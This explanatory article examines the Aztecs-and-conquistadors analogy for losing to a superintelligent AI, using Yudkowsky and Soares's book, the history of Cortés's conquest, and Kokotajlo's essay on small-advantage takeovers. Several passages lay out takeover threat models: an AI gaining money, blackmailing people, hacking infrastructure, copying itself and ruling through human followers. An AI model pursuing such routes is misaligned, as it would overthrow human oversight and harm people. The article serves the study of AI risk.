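# The Aztecs-and-conquistadors analogy for losing to a superior AI

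## The story of the warrior on the shore and what it is meant to show

The Aztecs-and-conquistadors analogy compares humanity facing a superintelligent AI with the Aztecs facing the Spanish expeditions of the sixteenth century. Its fullest version is a short story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. By superintelligence they mean an AI that outperforms the best humans at essentially every mental task. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods will be misaligned, with goals that differ from what its makers or humanity would want, and that it will take over and everyone will die. The name "Aztecs" refers to the Nahuatl-speaking people of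 Tenochtitlan, on the site of today's Mexico City, and to the empire they led. Historians usually call the people of the city the Mexica. The conquistadors were the members of the Spanish expeditions, one of which, under Hernán Cortés, took Tenochtitlan in 1521 with the help of a great many Indigenous allies.

### The story

The sixth chapter of the book opens with an Aztec warrior on a beach who sees a boat approaching that is bigger than any canoe. A friend is not alarmed, because only so many fighters can fit aboard, and says that anyone who thinks so few could win should explain exactly how. A lucky guesser suggests that the strangers might have a long stick that kills people when pointed at them. The friend calls this fantasy.

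The friend is right that a ship holds a limited crew, and knows what a crew of that size could do with the weapons known on that shore. The mistake is the unstated assumption that the strangers fight with roughly the same means. Demanding an exact mechanism makes this mistake hard to correct, because the true answer sounds worse than no answer at all. To people without gunpowder, an accurate description of a musket sounds like a description of a magic stick, so the guesser in the story loses the argument despite being right.

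So far the story shows only that being unable to name a weapon is poor evidence that no such weapon exists. That would be equally true if the strangers had arrived on a fishing raft. Yudkowsky added a further step when he retold the story to Chris Williamson on the podcast *Modern Wisdom*, in an episode that Spoken Goods' *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (2025) dates to 25 October 2025. In that version, one of the Aztecs answers the headcount by pointing at the ship. Our people could not have built it, this speaker reasons, so the strangers may have better weapons too. The ship is the one visible product of skills that the people on shore lack. They cannot list the other products of those skills, but they can reasonably expect that there are some. The analogy depends mainly on this step, and critics of the inference from Mexico to AI have most to say about it.

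The chapter's opening has a ship and a gun but no germs, though people often summarise the comparison as guns, ships and germs. The omission makes sense because the story is meant to show what a more capable opponent can devise. Smallpox would have been at least as hard to foresee from the beach as a musket, but the Spaniards did not invent or understand it.

### Motive first, then means

*Resources for Chapter 6*, a page of the book's official online supplement, confirms that the chapter is titled "We'd Lose" and lists questions it takes up: how an AI could beat humanity in a fight, how it could threaten anyone while stuck inside a computer, whether Yudkowsky and Soares are imagining technology that physics forbids, and whether even a superintelligence would need a long time to gain a decisive technological lead. These questions concern an AI's means of defeating humanity. Yudkowsky and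 Soares discuss motive in the previous chapter, "Its Favorite Things", where they argue that an AI with strange goals of its own would have no lasting reason to keep people around.

AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) illustrates the argument about motive with orangutans. Most people wish orangutans well, but people still clear their forests because they want the land. On this view, an AI could harm humans without hating them, by taking resources they need to live as it pursues some goal that its training happened to produce.

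The Aztec story does not support the claim that an AI would turn on its makers. Nobody on the beach discusses why the Spaniards have come, and the story is only about who would win a conflict. Some readers accept one half of the argument and doubt the other. The reviewer Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less persuaded that it would certainly decide to, and concludes that nobody should build one in either case.

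To discuss who would win, Yudkowsky and Soares use a distinction from their introduction between "hard calls" and "easy calls". Predicting where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after it drops into hot water is a hard call, while predicting that the ice will melt is an easy one. They decline to predict how a superintelligence would attack, because that is a hard call. They describe the claim that it could win as "a very easy call", a phrase Quirk quotes from the chapter. The friend in the Aztec story misses this distinction and treats ignorance of the details as if it settled the outcome.

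### From the chessboard to the refrigerator

Unlike the ice cube example, the chess example involves an opponent: Stockfish, a program much stronger than any human player. A person playing against it cannot predict its moves, since anyone who could do that reliably would play as well as Stockfish does. The person can still predict that Stockfish will win, for the same reason that its moves are hard to predict, which is that it is better at chess.

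Yudkowsky had worked out this comparison in more detail two years earlier, on the Bankless podcast in 2023. In the *Full Transcript* of that interview, he described Stockfish as efficient relative to a human player, meaning that its move may not be the best possible, but a human who substitutes a different one will do worse. He said that a superintelligence would stand in this relation to humanity on every subject, so anyone who thought they had spotted a better way for it to reach its goals would be mistaken. He also defined superintelligence more strictly than the book does, as able to beat "any human and the entire human civilization" at all cognitive tasks. The difference matters for a claim about who would win a war, because outperforming all people working together, with their laboratories and armies, is harder than outperforming each person separately.

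Chess is a limited model of the encounter on the shore, and Yudkowsky acknowledged in the interview that Stockfish plays on a very narrow board. In chess, both sides know the rules, can see every piece, and start with the same number of pieces. A player who loses to Stockfish can replay the game and see each move that beat them, all of them legal and of a familiar kind.

In the next example, the threat is less familiar. A portal is about to open between 1825 and 2025, and the people of 1825 have to decide whether to worry about what might come through. In Yudkowsky's telling on *Modern Wisdom*, they reason like the friend on the beach, saying that their soldiers are fierce and brave and that not many men can fit through a portal that size. Then a tank rolls out, followed by somebody with a tactical nuclear weapon. An officer of 1825 might conceivably have imagined the tank, as a cannon that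 moves under its own power behind iron plates. But even the best-informed physicist in Europe had no concept from which to guess at the bomb, because it draws its energy from the atomic nucleus, which Ernest Rutherford identified in 1911.

The refrigerator example goes a step further because the people of the past get to see the design. Suppose someone sends the plans back a thousand years, and a smith can make each part and check it against the drawing. The machine compresses a vapour, which heats up. The hot vapour loses heat through a coil of pipe and turns to liquid. The liquid then passes through a narrow opening to a region of lower pressure, where it evaporates and draws heat out of the box. The cold would still surprise the smith, because nobody a thousand years ago knew the relations between pressure, temperature and evaporation that the machine relies on.

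Quirk reads the chapter as an illustration of Arthur C. Clarke's remark that sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. The smith is a stronger example than Clarke's onlooker, who has not seen inside the machine, because the smith has built every piece of it by hand and understands it no better. For AI, the example weakens the case for relying on people to inspect an AI's plans before anyone carries them out. An inspector can follow every step of a plan and still miss what the steps will do together, if the plan relies on a regularity in nature unknown to the inspector.

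Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from these examples that the less the weaker side understands the rules of a contest, the more the stronger side can surprise it. In noughts and crosses, where a careful child can learn every line of play, a superintelligence could do no better than draw. In chess it would win by legal moves. In a contest fought with the whole physical world, the weaker side does not know which moves are legal, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect an attack by means "that we didn't understand was allowed by the rules." They expect the largest surprises in the areas scientists now understand least, and name biology and the human brain.

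*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, in the supplement, covers the biology in more detail. It points out that algae are already solar-powered factories, a few thousandths of a millimetre across, that copy themselves in less than a day, and that ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins, will build whatever protein their instructions specify. It adds that evolution has left much room for improvement. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are tens or hundreds of times weaker than the bonds in iron or diamond. Evolution settled on such material largely because small random changes to it often yield something that still works, and an engineer who plans ahead doesn't need that property.

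The same page also qualifies the Aztec story, though it doesn't present this as a qualification. It grants that a scientist in 1850 would have had great trouble guessing the inventions of the next hundred years, but says the scientist would not have been entirely helpless. It gives the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who calculated in 1959 that all the books in the world could fit in a cube of material a two-hundredth of an inch wide, allowing a hundred atoms for each bit of information. He knew the figure was safe because DNA already stores information in about fifty atoms per bit. Engineers have since moved closer to that density. A two-terabyte memory card holds about one fifty-seventh as much information as Feynman's cube, in a storage element 0.6 millimetres on a side. The guesser on the beach had nothing comparable to go on and was right by luck. People today can sometimes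 do better by asking what physics permits and what living things already do, and the page uses this reasoning to suggest microscopic machines as a likely form of the stick.

### Without the magic sticks

After arguing that an AI could have weapons people cannot imagine, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their conclusion does not depend on such "magic sticks" and that an AI could win by means people already understand. They set the argument aside partly for tactical reasons. Quirk observes that a writer making it has to give examples of technology that is hard to foresee and then admit that the real thing will probably be different, and that a reader may fixate on how implausible one example seems and forget that only one of many routes has to work.

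AI Frontiers lists the ordinary means in its summary. An AI with internet access can get money and pay people to act for it, or steal secrets and blackmail them. As evidence that this is feasible, the authors cite Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on X that asked its audience for money to hire a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. An AI could also break into the systems that run power grids and other infrastructure, and in time control robots. It can copy itself almost at once, whereas a human adult takes some twenty years to produce, and every copy can work without rest towards the same goal. In the fictional scenario in the second part of the book, the AI that defeats humanity begins at about the level of a "moderately genius human". *Resources for Part II* stresses that this scenario is not a prediction and that readers should not fix on any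 one narrative.

The conclusion therefore depends less on the warrior's story. A critic who rejects every speculative weapon still has to address the AI's advantages in copies, speed and money. The story is about a weapon that nobody could have listed in advance, so it doesn't support the claim that AI would have these other advantages. That claim needs evidence about AI systems.

### How far back the story goes

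Yudkowsky made this argument before he used the Aztecs to illustrate it. In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", an essay he posted in June 2022, the example is an air conditioner instead of a refrigerator, and people in the thirteenth century cannot see why the air comes out cold even with the design in front of them. He drew the same moral there about the human brain, arguing that people understand it too poorly to know how an opponent might exploit it. In a March 2023 article for TIME magazine, he compared humanity facing a hostile superhuman intelligence to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish, the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first, and *Australopithecus* fighting *Homo sapiens*. The second comparison is a short version of the time portal example, with a gap of a thousand years instead of two hundred.

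The Aztec version can be documented only from September 2025, when the book came out. The *Modern Wisdom* telling followed about five weeks later. Yudkowsky may well have used it earlier in conversation or online. Daniel Kokotajlo had separately connected the conquest to AI risk in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, published by AI Impacts on 29 February 2020. He focused on how small an advantage the Spaniards had needed.

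## What happened in Mexico, and where the story departs from it

In the story, the warrior sees a single ship and has to judge it on the spot. The Mexica had about four years to judge the Spaniards, from the first Spanish ships off the coast in 1517 to the surrender of Tenochtitlan in August 1521. By then the Spaniards had lived in the city as guests, fled from it and come back with a far larger army. The historians of the conquest don't write about Yudkowsky or AI, and most of their work is many years older than his book.

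### From the first ships to the fall of the city

Francisco Hernández de Córdoba landed in Yucatán in 1517, and Maya fighters drove him off, inflicting devastating losses, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Tenochtitlán, June 30, 1521*, an essay that draws on the military historian Ross Hassig. The worst fighting was at Champotón, on the peninsula's west coast. The soldier Bernal Díaz del Castillo recalled in his memoirs that the Spaniards used muskets and crossbows there, so guns did not save the expedition. Juan de Grijalva followed in 1518, also fought the Maya, and sailed on to central Veracruz, where he met the Aztecs.

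Hernán Cortés left Cuba in early 1519 against the wishes of its governor, Diego Velázquez, and anchored near modern Veracruz that April. He founded a town whose council declared him answerable only to the king, and scuttled his ships so his men could not go home. In August he marched inland. The Tlaxcalans, long at war with the Aztecs, fought him for several days and then allied with him. On 8 November he entered Tenochtitlan, an island city of at least 200,000 people, joined to the shore by causeways.

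Historians dispute what happened next. Cortés told the king that Moctezuma, the Mexica ruler, had accepted Spanish sovereignty, and that he had taken him prisoner within a week. Weapons and Warfare accepts the early arrest. Camilla Townsend, who works from Nahuatl texts and later wrote *Fifth Sun*, a history of the Aztecs, finds it hard to believe in *Burying the White Gods* (2003) and dates the arrest to April 1520. She notes that some five hundred Spaniards with one translator depended for every meal on the people they were supposedly ruling. Cortés also had a legal reason to lie. The king could annex only territory that came to him voluntarily or through a just war, and if Moctezuma had sworn loyalty, any later resistance counted as rebellion. In *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, the historian Matthew Restall calls European accounts of this kind "mythistory", which The New York Review of Books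 explains as real events that their tellers shaped for political gain.

In the spring of 1520 Pánfilo de Narváez landed with more than eight hundred soldiers and orders from Velázquez to capture Cortés. Cortés went to the coast, defeated him and took over his men. Meanwhile, his garrison in Tenochtitlan massacred thousands of unarmed nobles at a religious festival, and the city revolted. Cortés returned in June with over 1,300 Spaniards and 2,000 Tlaxcalans, was trapped there, and broke out on the night of the 30th. Either his own people or the Spaniards killed Moctezuma during the uprising. Cortés admitted to losing 154 Spaniards in the flight, and John Walker repeats that figure for the Warfare History Network. Townsend puts the number at between four and six hundred, and Weapons and Warfare at more than 865.

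Smallpox reached the city that autumn. Cortés came back to the valley around the new year, won over or subdued the surrounding towns, and on 28 April 1521 launched thirteen brigantines, small oared warships with a cannon in the bow, to cut the island off from food and water. Three armies then attacked along the causeways. On 30 June the Mexica lured some of the attackers across a gap in one causeway, captured sixty-eight Spaniards and sacrificed them. Most of Cortés's allies then went home, but they later came back, and the city surrendered on 13 August.

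Every count of these forces is approximate. According to a 2007 *Military History* magazine article on HistoryNet, the conquistadors who supplied the figures wanted rewards from the crown and exaggerated the odds against them. Spanish petitioners also deliberately understated the number of Indigenous troops, according to *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest*. Estimates of the landing force vary. Douglas Daniel's *Tactical Factors in the Spanish Conquest of the Aztecs* (1992) and a second HistoryNet article use Díaz's figure of 508 soldiers, a third HistoryNet article gives 553, and Weapons and Warfare gives at most 450 men.

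| | Spaniards | Horses | Firearms and cannon | Indigenous allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, spring 1519 | 450 to 553, plus about 100 sailors on the higher counts | 16 | 13 harquebuses, 10 heavy guns, 4 light cannon | none |
| March inland, August 1519 | about 300 | 15 to 17 | about 15 harquebuses, 4 light cannon | 40 to 50 Totonac fighters, 200 porters |
| Siege, spring 1521 | 900 to 1,300 | 86 | 118 crossbows and harquebuses together, 18 cannon | 60,000 to 100,000 |

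### Guns, steel, horses and boats

Cortés did have guns, the analogy's "stick that kills", but very few of them. According to HistoryNet, he had fifteen harquebuses, or matchlock muskets, in the fighting against Tlaxcala. Each took about a minute and a half to load and fire, so together they could fire ten shots a minute, fewer than two Tlaxcalan archers could. Crossbows took about a minute, and falconets, which were light breech-loading cannon, took half a minute. Men holding weapons of fifteen pounds or more grew unsteady after half an hour, and the porters could have carried only enough ammunition for seven to twelve hours of hard fighting.

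Guns and crossbows still did real damage. Their balls and bolts went through quilted cotton armour from a distance at which Aztec arrows and darts did little to Spanish steel. On the causeways, the Spaniards could concentrate their fire because their attackers advanced on a narrow front. The *Annals of Tlatelolco*, one of the earliest Nahuatl accounts, attributes the deaths of war leaders to "the guns and iron bolts."

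Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), ranks the long steel sword above the gun and the horse. The Times Higher Education reviewer, in *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, objects that Restall underrates mounted lancers, whose opponents had no horses. Daniel favors the horse too, and calls cavalry the "arm of decision". At Cintla, on the Gulf coast in 1519, thirteen horsemen routed a huge Maya force that was already fighting the Spanish infantry. Daniel also credits the infantry, which fought shoulder to shoulder and could hold an enemy in place while the horsemen broke up the ranks. Mexica warriors each needed about six feet to swing their obsidian-edged swords, which left gaps that a horse could get through.

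Terrain explains much of this disagreement. Horses won battles on open ground but were of little use on a broken causeway or among houses, where the Mexica had their greatest successes. On the lake, the brigantines mattered most. Cortés, who had every reason to praise his cavalry, wrote of the boats that "the key to the war lay with them." Workers cut the boats' timber in Tlaxcala, and the rigging came from the ships he had scuttled.

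### Smallpox

*Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (Robert McCaa, 1994) traces the epidemic through sixteenth-century texts. Smallpox reached the coast with Narváez in April or May 1520, a year after Cortés, and spread slowly inland to Tenochtitlan, arriving in September or October. The Mexica had already driven the Spaniards out by then, and the epidemic had passed through the city before the siege.

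The smallpox epidemic lasted about sixty days there. Nobody had immunity from an earlier outbreak, so adults and children fell ill together, and many starved because no one was well enough to bring them food. McCaa thinks the lack of nursing was a large part of why the disease was so deadly in Mexico, when in Spain it was a fairly mild childhood illness. He cites an epidemic among the Hopi in 1898–99, in which about 6 per cent of patients who accepted nursing died, compared with 74 per cent of those who declined it. The death toll in Mexico is uncertain. Francis Brooks argued that the outbreak was mild, while Weapons and Warfare gives a toll of 40 per cent of the population within a year. McCaa rejects Brooks's reading of the sources and estimates that between a tenth and a half of the population died, perhaps near the middle of that range.

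Smallpox killed people on both sides. Cuitlahuac, who succeeded Moctezuma and led the fighting that expelled the Spaniards, died of it after eighty days as ruler. It also killed Maxixcatzin, the Tlaxcalan lord who had persuaded his people to stay with Cortés after the Spaniards fled. Because the allies suffered too, neither Hassig nor Townsend treats population loss as enough to explain the defeat. The political damage was worse for the Mexica, who had three rulers in less than six months. A new ruler normally raided subject towns to secure their obedience, but Cuauhtemoc, the last of the three, had no time to do so. Meanwhile, Cortés was choosing successors for allied lords who had died.

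No Spaniard planned the epidemic. The earliest report comes from Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, a judge who sailed with Narváez. He wrote in August 1520 that Cuban Indians in the fleet had infected the mainland and done great harm. McCaa reads this as a complaint about recklessness with a valuable colony. The conquistador Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia later credited God with removing many warriors he would otherwise have had to fight.

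### Whose war it was

At the siege, each of the three armies on the causeways had fewer than two hundred Spaniards and between 20,000 and 30,000 Indigenous troops. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo follows Restall in rejecting the tale that five hundred Spaniards toppled an empire. Restall regards the conquest as "in many respects a civil war between natives", in the words of Publishers Weekly's review of his book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*.

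Tlaxcala had strong reasons to join Cortés. The Aztecs had encircled it, picked off its allies and cut off its trade in cotton and salt, and HistoryNet estimates that it was perhaps two decades from defeat. Its army had come close to destroying Cortés in 1519. After several days of fighting he had lost about fifty of his three hundred men, most of the rest were wounded, and food was running out. Two Tlaxcalan lords disagreed about whether to finish him off, and the one who wanted to stop withdrew his troops. The Tlaxcalans had seen what cannon and crossbows did to their own ranks. In Mexican warfare an army usually won by breaking the enemy's line and pouring through the gap, which was very hard to do when both sides had the same weapons. The Spaniards could break the line but were too few to exploit the gap, and the Tlaxcalans had enough men to do it.

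Others had their own quarrels. In Tetzcoco, the empire's second city, Ixtlilxochitl had fought a civil war against an Aztec-backed king, and he joined Cortés as soon as the Spaniards entered the valley. The empire left local rulers in place as long as they paid tribute, so they could easily change sides. Carballo adds that the allies expected any new overlord to govern just as loosely, but that Spain intended to rule much more directly. The Aztecs "never saw themselves as a single people", according to a Cambridge University Press post, so the allies were not betraying their own people.

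The story leaves all of this out. The friend on the beach counts the crew and misjudges the threat only because of what the crew is carrying. In 1521, counting the crews would have been misleading mainly because about 99 percent of the attackers had not come by ship.

Townsend accepts that the Spaniards would have starved or been defeated without allies, but argues that technology kept the allies with them. Tlaxcala made peace after Cortés had burned more than ten of its villages, while his long-range weapons kept its warriors from doing the same to his camp. Seven ships brought men and supplies in mid-1520 and three more came in early 1521, and towns joined the Spaniards as they saw Spanish strength grow. Historians commonly say that the allies who left after 30 June 1521 returned because Mexica priests had promised a victory within eight days and none came. By Cortés's own account, a ship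 had also just landed powder and crossbows. He was not a neutral witness, but HistoryNet, which calls the conquest a Tlaxcalan victory, also says the Tlaxcalans chose him for his weapons. Townsend argues that the ship's arrival mattered most because more ships could follow.

### What the Mexica knew

Moctezuma had the sea watched after Spanish ships were first sighted in 1517. In later Spanish accounts, his messengers marvel at floating hills and houses. Townsend suspects a mistranslation, because the Nahuatl word for a boat literally means "water-house" and the word for a settlement means "water-hill". The messengers probably saw a boat larger than their own, as the warrior in the story does.

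When Cortés landed, court painters recorded the number of his men, his boats and his "deer", the nearest word they had for horses. Before marching inland, he put on a display of cavalry and artillery for the Aztecs on the coast. In the *Florentine Codex*, a history that Nahua students compiled in the 1550s under the friar Bernardino de Sahagún, the envoys describe to Moctezuma the Spaniards' iron weapons and armour, then their horses, then their war dogs, and conclude that the Mexica are no match for the strangers. This part of the codex is weaker evidence than its chapters on the siege, because the old men the students interviewed had probably fought as young warriors but had not sat in Moctezuma's council. Still, Cortés himself reported finding Moctezuma's messengers in every town on his route. Townsend argues that Moctezuma let Cortés into the city because the messengers had learned that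 the Spaniards won in open country, and a costly battle outside the capital would have encouraged subject peoples to revolt.

Once war came, the Mexica adapted quickly. They captured a cannon but had neither the powder nor the skill to use it, so they sank it in the lake to keep the Spaniards from recovering it. Their canoes zigzagged to spoil the gunners' aim. They planted sharpened stakes in the lake bed against the brigantines and lured two boats into the shallows. Against horses they dug pits and made extra-long spears, and at Xochimilco a mass of men with improvised pikes stopped a charge and dragged Cortés from the saddle. They knew that horses were animals, as Nancy Fitch (2004) notes in a teaching page for the American Historical Association. Robert William Martin's *A Reevaluation of the Role of War Captives in the Aztec Empire* rejects the old explanation that the Mexica lost because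 they were trying to take captives for sacrifice.

Infantry can stop cavalry by standing in a dense block, but the Mexica could not use this defense. Hassig, whom Daniel quotes, observed that such a block would have been a better target for Spanish guns, and that professional warriors would have needed long retraining to fight in it. In the story, people lose because they don't understand the weapon. In Mexico that ignorance passed within months, but the Mexica still had no steel, gunpowder, horses or ocean-going ships.

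### The white gods

A much older tale makes the Mexica far more helpless than Yudkowsky does. In it, they mistake Cortés for Quetzalcoatl, a god who had left for the east and promised to return in the year Cortés landed. Nobody in Yudkowsky's version mistakes the newcomers for gods, but many readers will have the older tale in mind.

Townsend uses the texts to refute the story that the Mexica took the Spaniards for gods. Cortés never wrote that anyone took him for one. His chaplain, Francisco López de Gómara, was among the first to make the claim in print, in 1552, and had never been to the Americas. Susan Gillespie, who studied every sixteenth-century text in which Quetzalcoatl appears, found that the full story of the returning god did not exist until Sahagún edited the *Florentine Codex* in the 1560s. Even in the codex the dates do not fit, since the Mexica take Grijalva for Quetzalcoatl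 in 1518.

People did call the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god". The word also covered capricious spirits and the humans who impersonated deities in ceremonies. Díaz tells a story that fits these meanings better. When some local allies wanted a *teotl* to send against the Aztecs, Cortés picked an old musketeer who was lame, scarred and blind in one eye, and sent him through the forest firing into the air.

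Townsend also offers a reason why Nahuas came to repeat the tale. Sahagún's assistants were sons and grandsons of the Mexica elite, the class that others could blame for not seeing the invasion coming, and a story of omens and prophecy gave their families an excuse.

### How much technology decided

Townsend rejects the idea that the Aztecs took the Spaniards for gods and attributes the conquest to technology instead. She includes weapons, ships, navigation and the printing press, which had spread news of the Americas across Europe while the Aztecs did not yet know what to call the newcomers. She relies on the biologist Jared Diamond, whose *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) traces such gaps in technology back to farming. Wheat, peas and other protein-rich plants grew wild in the Fertile Crescent and spread easily along the east–west axis of Eurasia, while Mesoamericans needed millennia to turn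 a nearly useless grass into maize. Settled farming therefore came later in Mexico, as did the larger populations and inventions that follow from it. Townsend values this argument because it explains why the Spaniards had steel without supposing that they were more intelligent.

Diamond's *The Evolution of Guns and Germs* sets out to explain the broad pattern of history on every continent over 13,000 years, and an answer at that scale can be right without explaining why Tenochtitlan fell in August 1521. A piece on History News Network objects that using guns, germs and steel as a blanket explanation hides the rivalries among Native peoples that colonists exploited. Restall grants that weapons mattered, but calls the view that "weaponry explains everything" a modern form of the old myth of European superiority. Much recent scholarship leans toward his view, according to the review essay *Exorcising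 the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*. *The Fall of the Aztecs*, from a Macmillan college textbook, flatly denies that technology defeated the Mexica.

*Technology, Disease, and Colonial Conquests, Sixteenth to Eighteenth Centuries*, edited by George Raudzens (2003), collects essays against the guns-and-germs theories. Its publisher suggests that the conquered may sometimes have had the better technology, including communications and transport, and that disease hit invaders as hard as the invaded. Neither point fits Mexico well, since the Spaniards had the ocean-going ships and most of them had survived smallpox as children. In his own chapter, Raudzens asks whether Europeans won their early colonies by "outfighting or outpopulating". Settler numbers cannot explain the fall of Tenochtitlan, because there were hardly any settlers yet.

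Townsend's boldest claim is that Cortés "or some other soon-to-follow expedition" would inevitably have conquered the Aztecs. She cites later European victories against large numbers in Peru and elsewhere in the Americas. Daniel warns against this impression of inevitability, and Hassig identifies many moments when the conquest could have failed. In the trap of 30 June 1521, four Mexica warriors were dragging Cortés away when the soldier Cristóbal de Olea killed them and died freeing him. If Olea had been slower, that expedition might well have ended, but Townsend's claim also covers later expeditions.

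## The other lesson: a small advantage can be enough

Daniel Kokotajlo takes nearly the opposite lesson from the conquest. He is struck by how ordinary the Spaniards' weapons were. In a 2020 essay for AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, he argues that an AI might need only a modest advantage over its opponents to take over the world. Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about superintelligence.

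Kokotajlo was replying to what he calls "the China Argument", which says that China is far more capable than any single person and still cannot take over the world, so an AI would have to be far more capable than any person to do it. The argument assumes that taking over the world requires more power than everyone else combined. On that assumption, an AI that starts out in one laboratory with little money could succeed only with god-like technology. In a review he added to the AI Impacts essay in December 2021, Kokotajlo said that many people he respected still thought this way. To show why this mattered, he cited a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who gave a misaligned AI only a 40 per cent chance of taking over even if it had already escaped, sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage.

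### Pizarro and Albuquerque

Kokotajlo estimates that Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had. Francisco Pizarro entered the much larger Inca empire in 1532 with even fewer soldiers, 168. A civil war was just ending, and the winner, Atahualpa, let the Spaniards approach because they said they came in peace. They ambushed his retinue and took him hostage. Pizarro gave orders through Atahualpa for months, then killed him, allied with some of the Inca generals and took Cuzco, the capital. Manco Inca, one of the puppet rulers Pizarro installed, escaped and led a revolt that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake the city. According to Restall, the Spanish had fewer than a thousand Andean allies when Manco's siege of Cuzco began and more than four thousand later, after two of Manco's brothers had changed sides. The Spanish did not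 gain complete control until 1572.

Kokotajlo also uses the example of the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, because the usual explanations for Mexico and Peru don't explain his conquests. In 1506 Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan to seize the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean and shut other traders out. By 1513 he had largely succeeded, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. His opponents had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannon than he did. Local allies helped him, but plague and civil war did not. Kokotajlo thinks the Portuguese had somewhat better ships, armour and cannon, but doubts that ships alone explain the result, because Albuquerque often fought on land, storming port cities or defending them.

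However, Albuquerque wanted ports and did not try to rule the empires behind them, so his success was less like taking over the world. Kokotajlo's main critic, Matthew Barnett, thought we could learn little about AI from such a different case. Kokotajlo replied that one of the ports, Malacca, was a city-state with far more people and soldiers than Albuquerque had.

Kokotajlo had not heard of Albuquerque on the morning he began the essay. He guessed from Cortés and Pizarro that there would be a third case from the same period, and found one after about twenty minutes of searching. But a search for successful conquerors will find them however many others failed. The essay says the conquistadors did not have many failures. When a listener asked about this at a talk that June, Kokotajlo recalled perhaps six to twelve parties that had wandered around the Americas and starved, and supposed that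 some attempts on India had failed too. The Maya also drove off Hernández de Córdoba in 1517. These failures don't refute the claim that conquest by a small force is "occasionally possible", but they matter for estimating how often it works.

### What he thinks carries over to AI

The essay concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region despite having a tiny share of the world's resources, only somewhat better technology and cunning, little knowledge of the region, and quarrels in its own ranks.

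The conquistadors made up for their lack of resources by getting local people to fight for them. Kokotajlo therefore suggests imagining a war between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers, instead of a war between humans and robots. In this scenario, the advised side wins, and the advisers eventually become the real rulers, using the humans who obey them to suppress the rest.

Kokotajlo argues for the importance of cunning by imagining that Cortés had given all his equipment to five hundred local warriors, trained them to use it expertly and left. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, although they knew the country far better than the Spaniards did. He guesses that the Spaniards were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had practice. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent a century taking ports along the African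 coast. An AI would have no such practice, but he thinks greater intelligence might make up for it. Townsend's account of Mexico suggests that the warriors would also have failed because no more ships would have come to supply them.

Kokotajlo thinks the only technological advantage an AI might need is better software for flying drones, aiming missile defences, breaking into computers and writing propaganda. In a world already full of AIs that people mostly control, a rebel AI might only have to be a little better than the others.

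Cortés also knew almost nothing about Mexico when he sailed. An AI that escaped its makers knowing only a few facts about them could likewise learn the rest as it went, if it learned quickly. Kokotajlo also concludes that AIs could conquer the world while competing fiercely with each other, but this lesson has weaker support. Cortés did have to defeat an army sent to arrest him, Pizarro's men fought a civil war among themselves, and Albuquerque took Malacca against a rival's orders. But when Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler exploited the Spaniards' divisions as the Spaniards exploited local ones, he answers mainly that the Spaniards were presumably united "in the ways that mattered", which doesn't explain much.

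In his June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you." A conqueror does this partly by winning battles and partly by becoming a better Schelling point than rival claimants. A Schelling point is a choice that people settle on because each expects the others to settle on it too. Every victory brings allies for the next battle, so the conqueror never has to beat everybody at once.

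In the written discussion that followed, a reader reasoned that if conquest spreads like an epidemic, then once an advantage passes some threshold, the size of the conquest depends mostly on how many people there are to conquer. Billionaires are similar, since they are not a million times cleverer or luckier than other people. Kokotajlo agreed. From a list of the Spaniards' assets, he would have guessed that they could beat a force ten times their size, but they had beaten empires about ten thousand times their size. Another reader asked why no empire has covered the world if conquest feeds on itself. The replies were that distance slows communication and that large empires are hard to hold together. It isn't obvious that either limit would apply to an AI that can copy itself.

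### The dispute over disease

Barnett, who also writes about the future of AI, argued that Kokotajlo had left out the main cause, disease. By some estimates, Old World diseases killed 90 to 95 per cent of the people of the Americas. In Africa, where people had immunity to those diseases, Europeans conquered little before the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas. If disease was the main cause, Barnett said, people worried about AI should study engineered pandemics rather than a small advantage in cunning.

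Kokotajlo replied that even if disease had destroyed nine-tenths of the empires' strength, the conquistadors would have beaten opponents a thousand times their size instead of ten thousand times, which is still astonishing. Barnett thought this underestimated the damage an epidemic does. A society that loses nine people in ten also loses its chain of command, and many of the survivors are sick or hungry, so it may have far less than a tenth of its old strength. Kokotajlo answered that, as far as he knew, the Black Death had not let small bands of adventurers take over European kingdoms, though he had not checked.

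Their disagreement was narrower than it seemed. Barnett accepted that small groups with slight advantages can take over large areas, but he denied that slight advantages are often enough by themselves.

Kokotajlo at first partly accepted the criticism and added the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to the essay. After reading what he called "three giant history books", he withdrew the caveat, and in the 2021 review he described the criticism as "pretty wrong". He has a reasonable case for Mexico. Cortés had won over Tlaxcala before smallpox reached the mainland, the epidemic struck his allies too, and the 90 per cent figure covers many later outbreaks.

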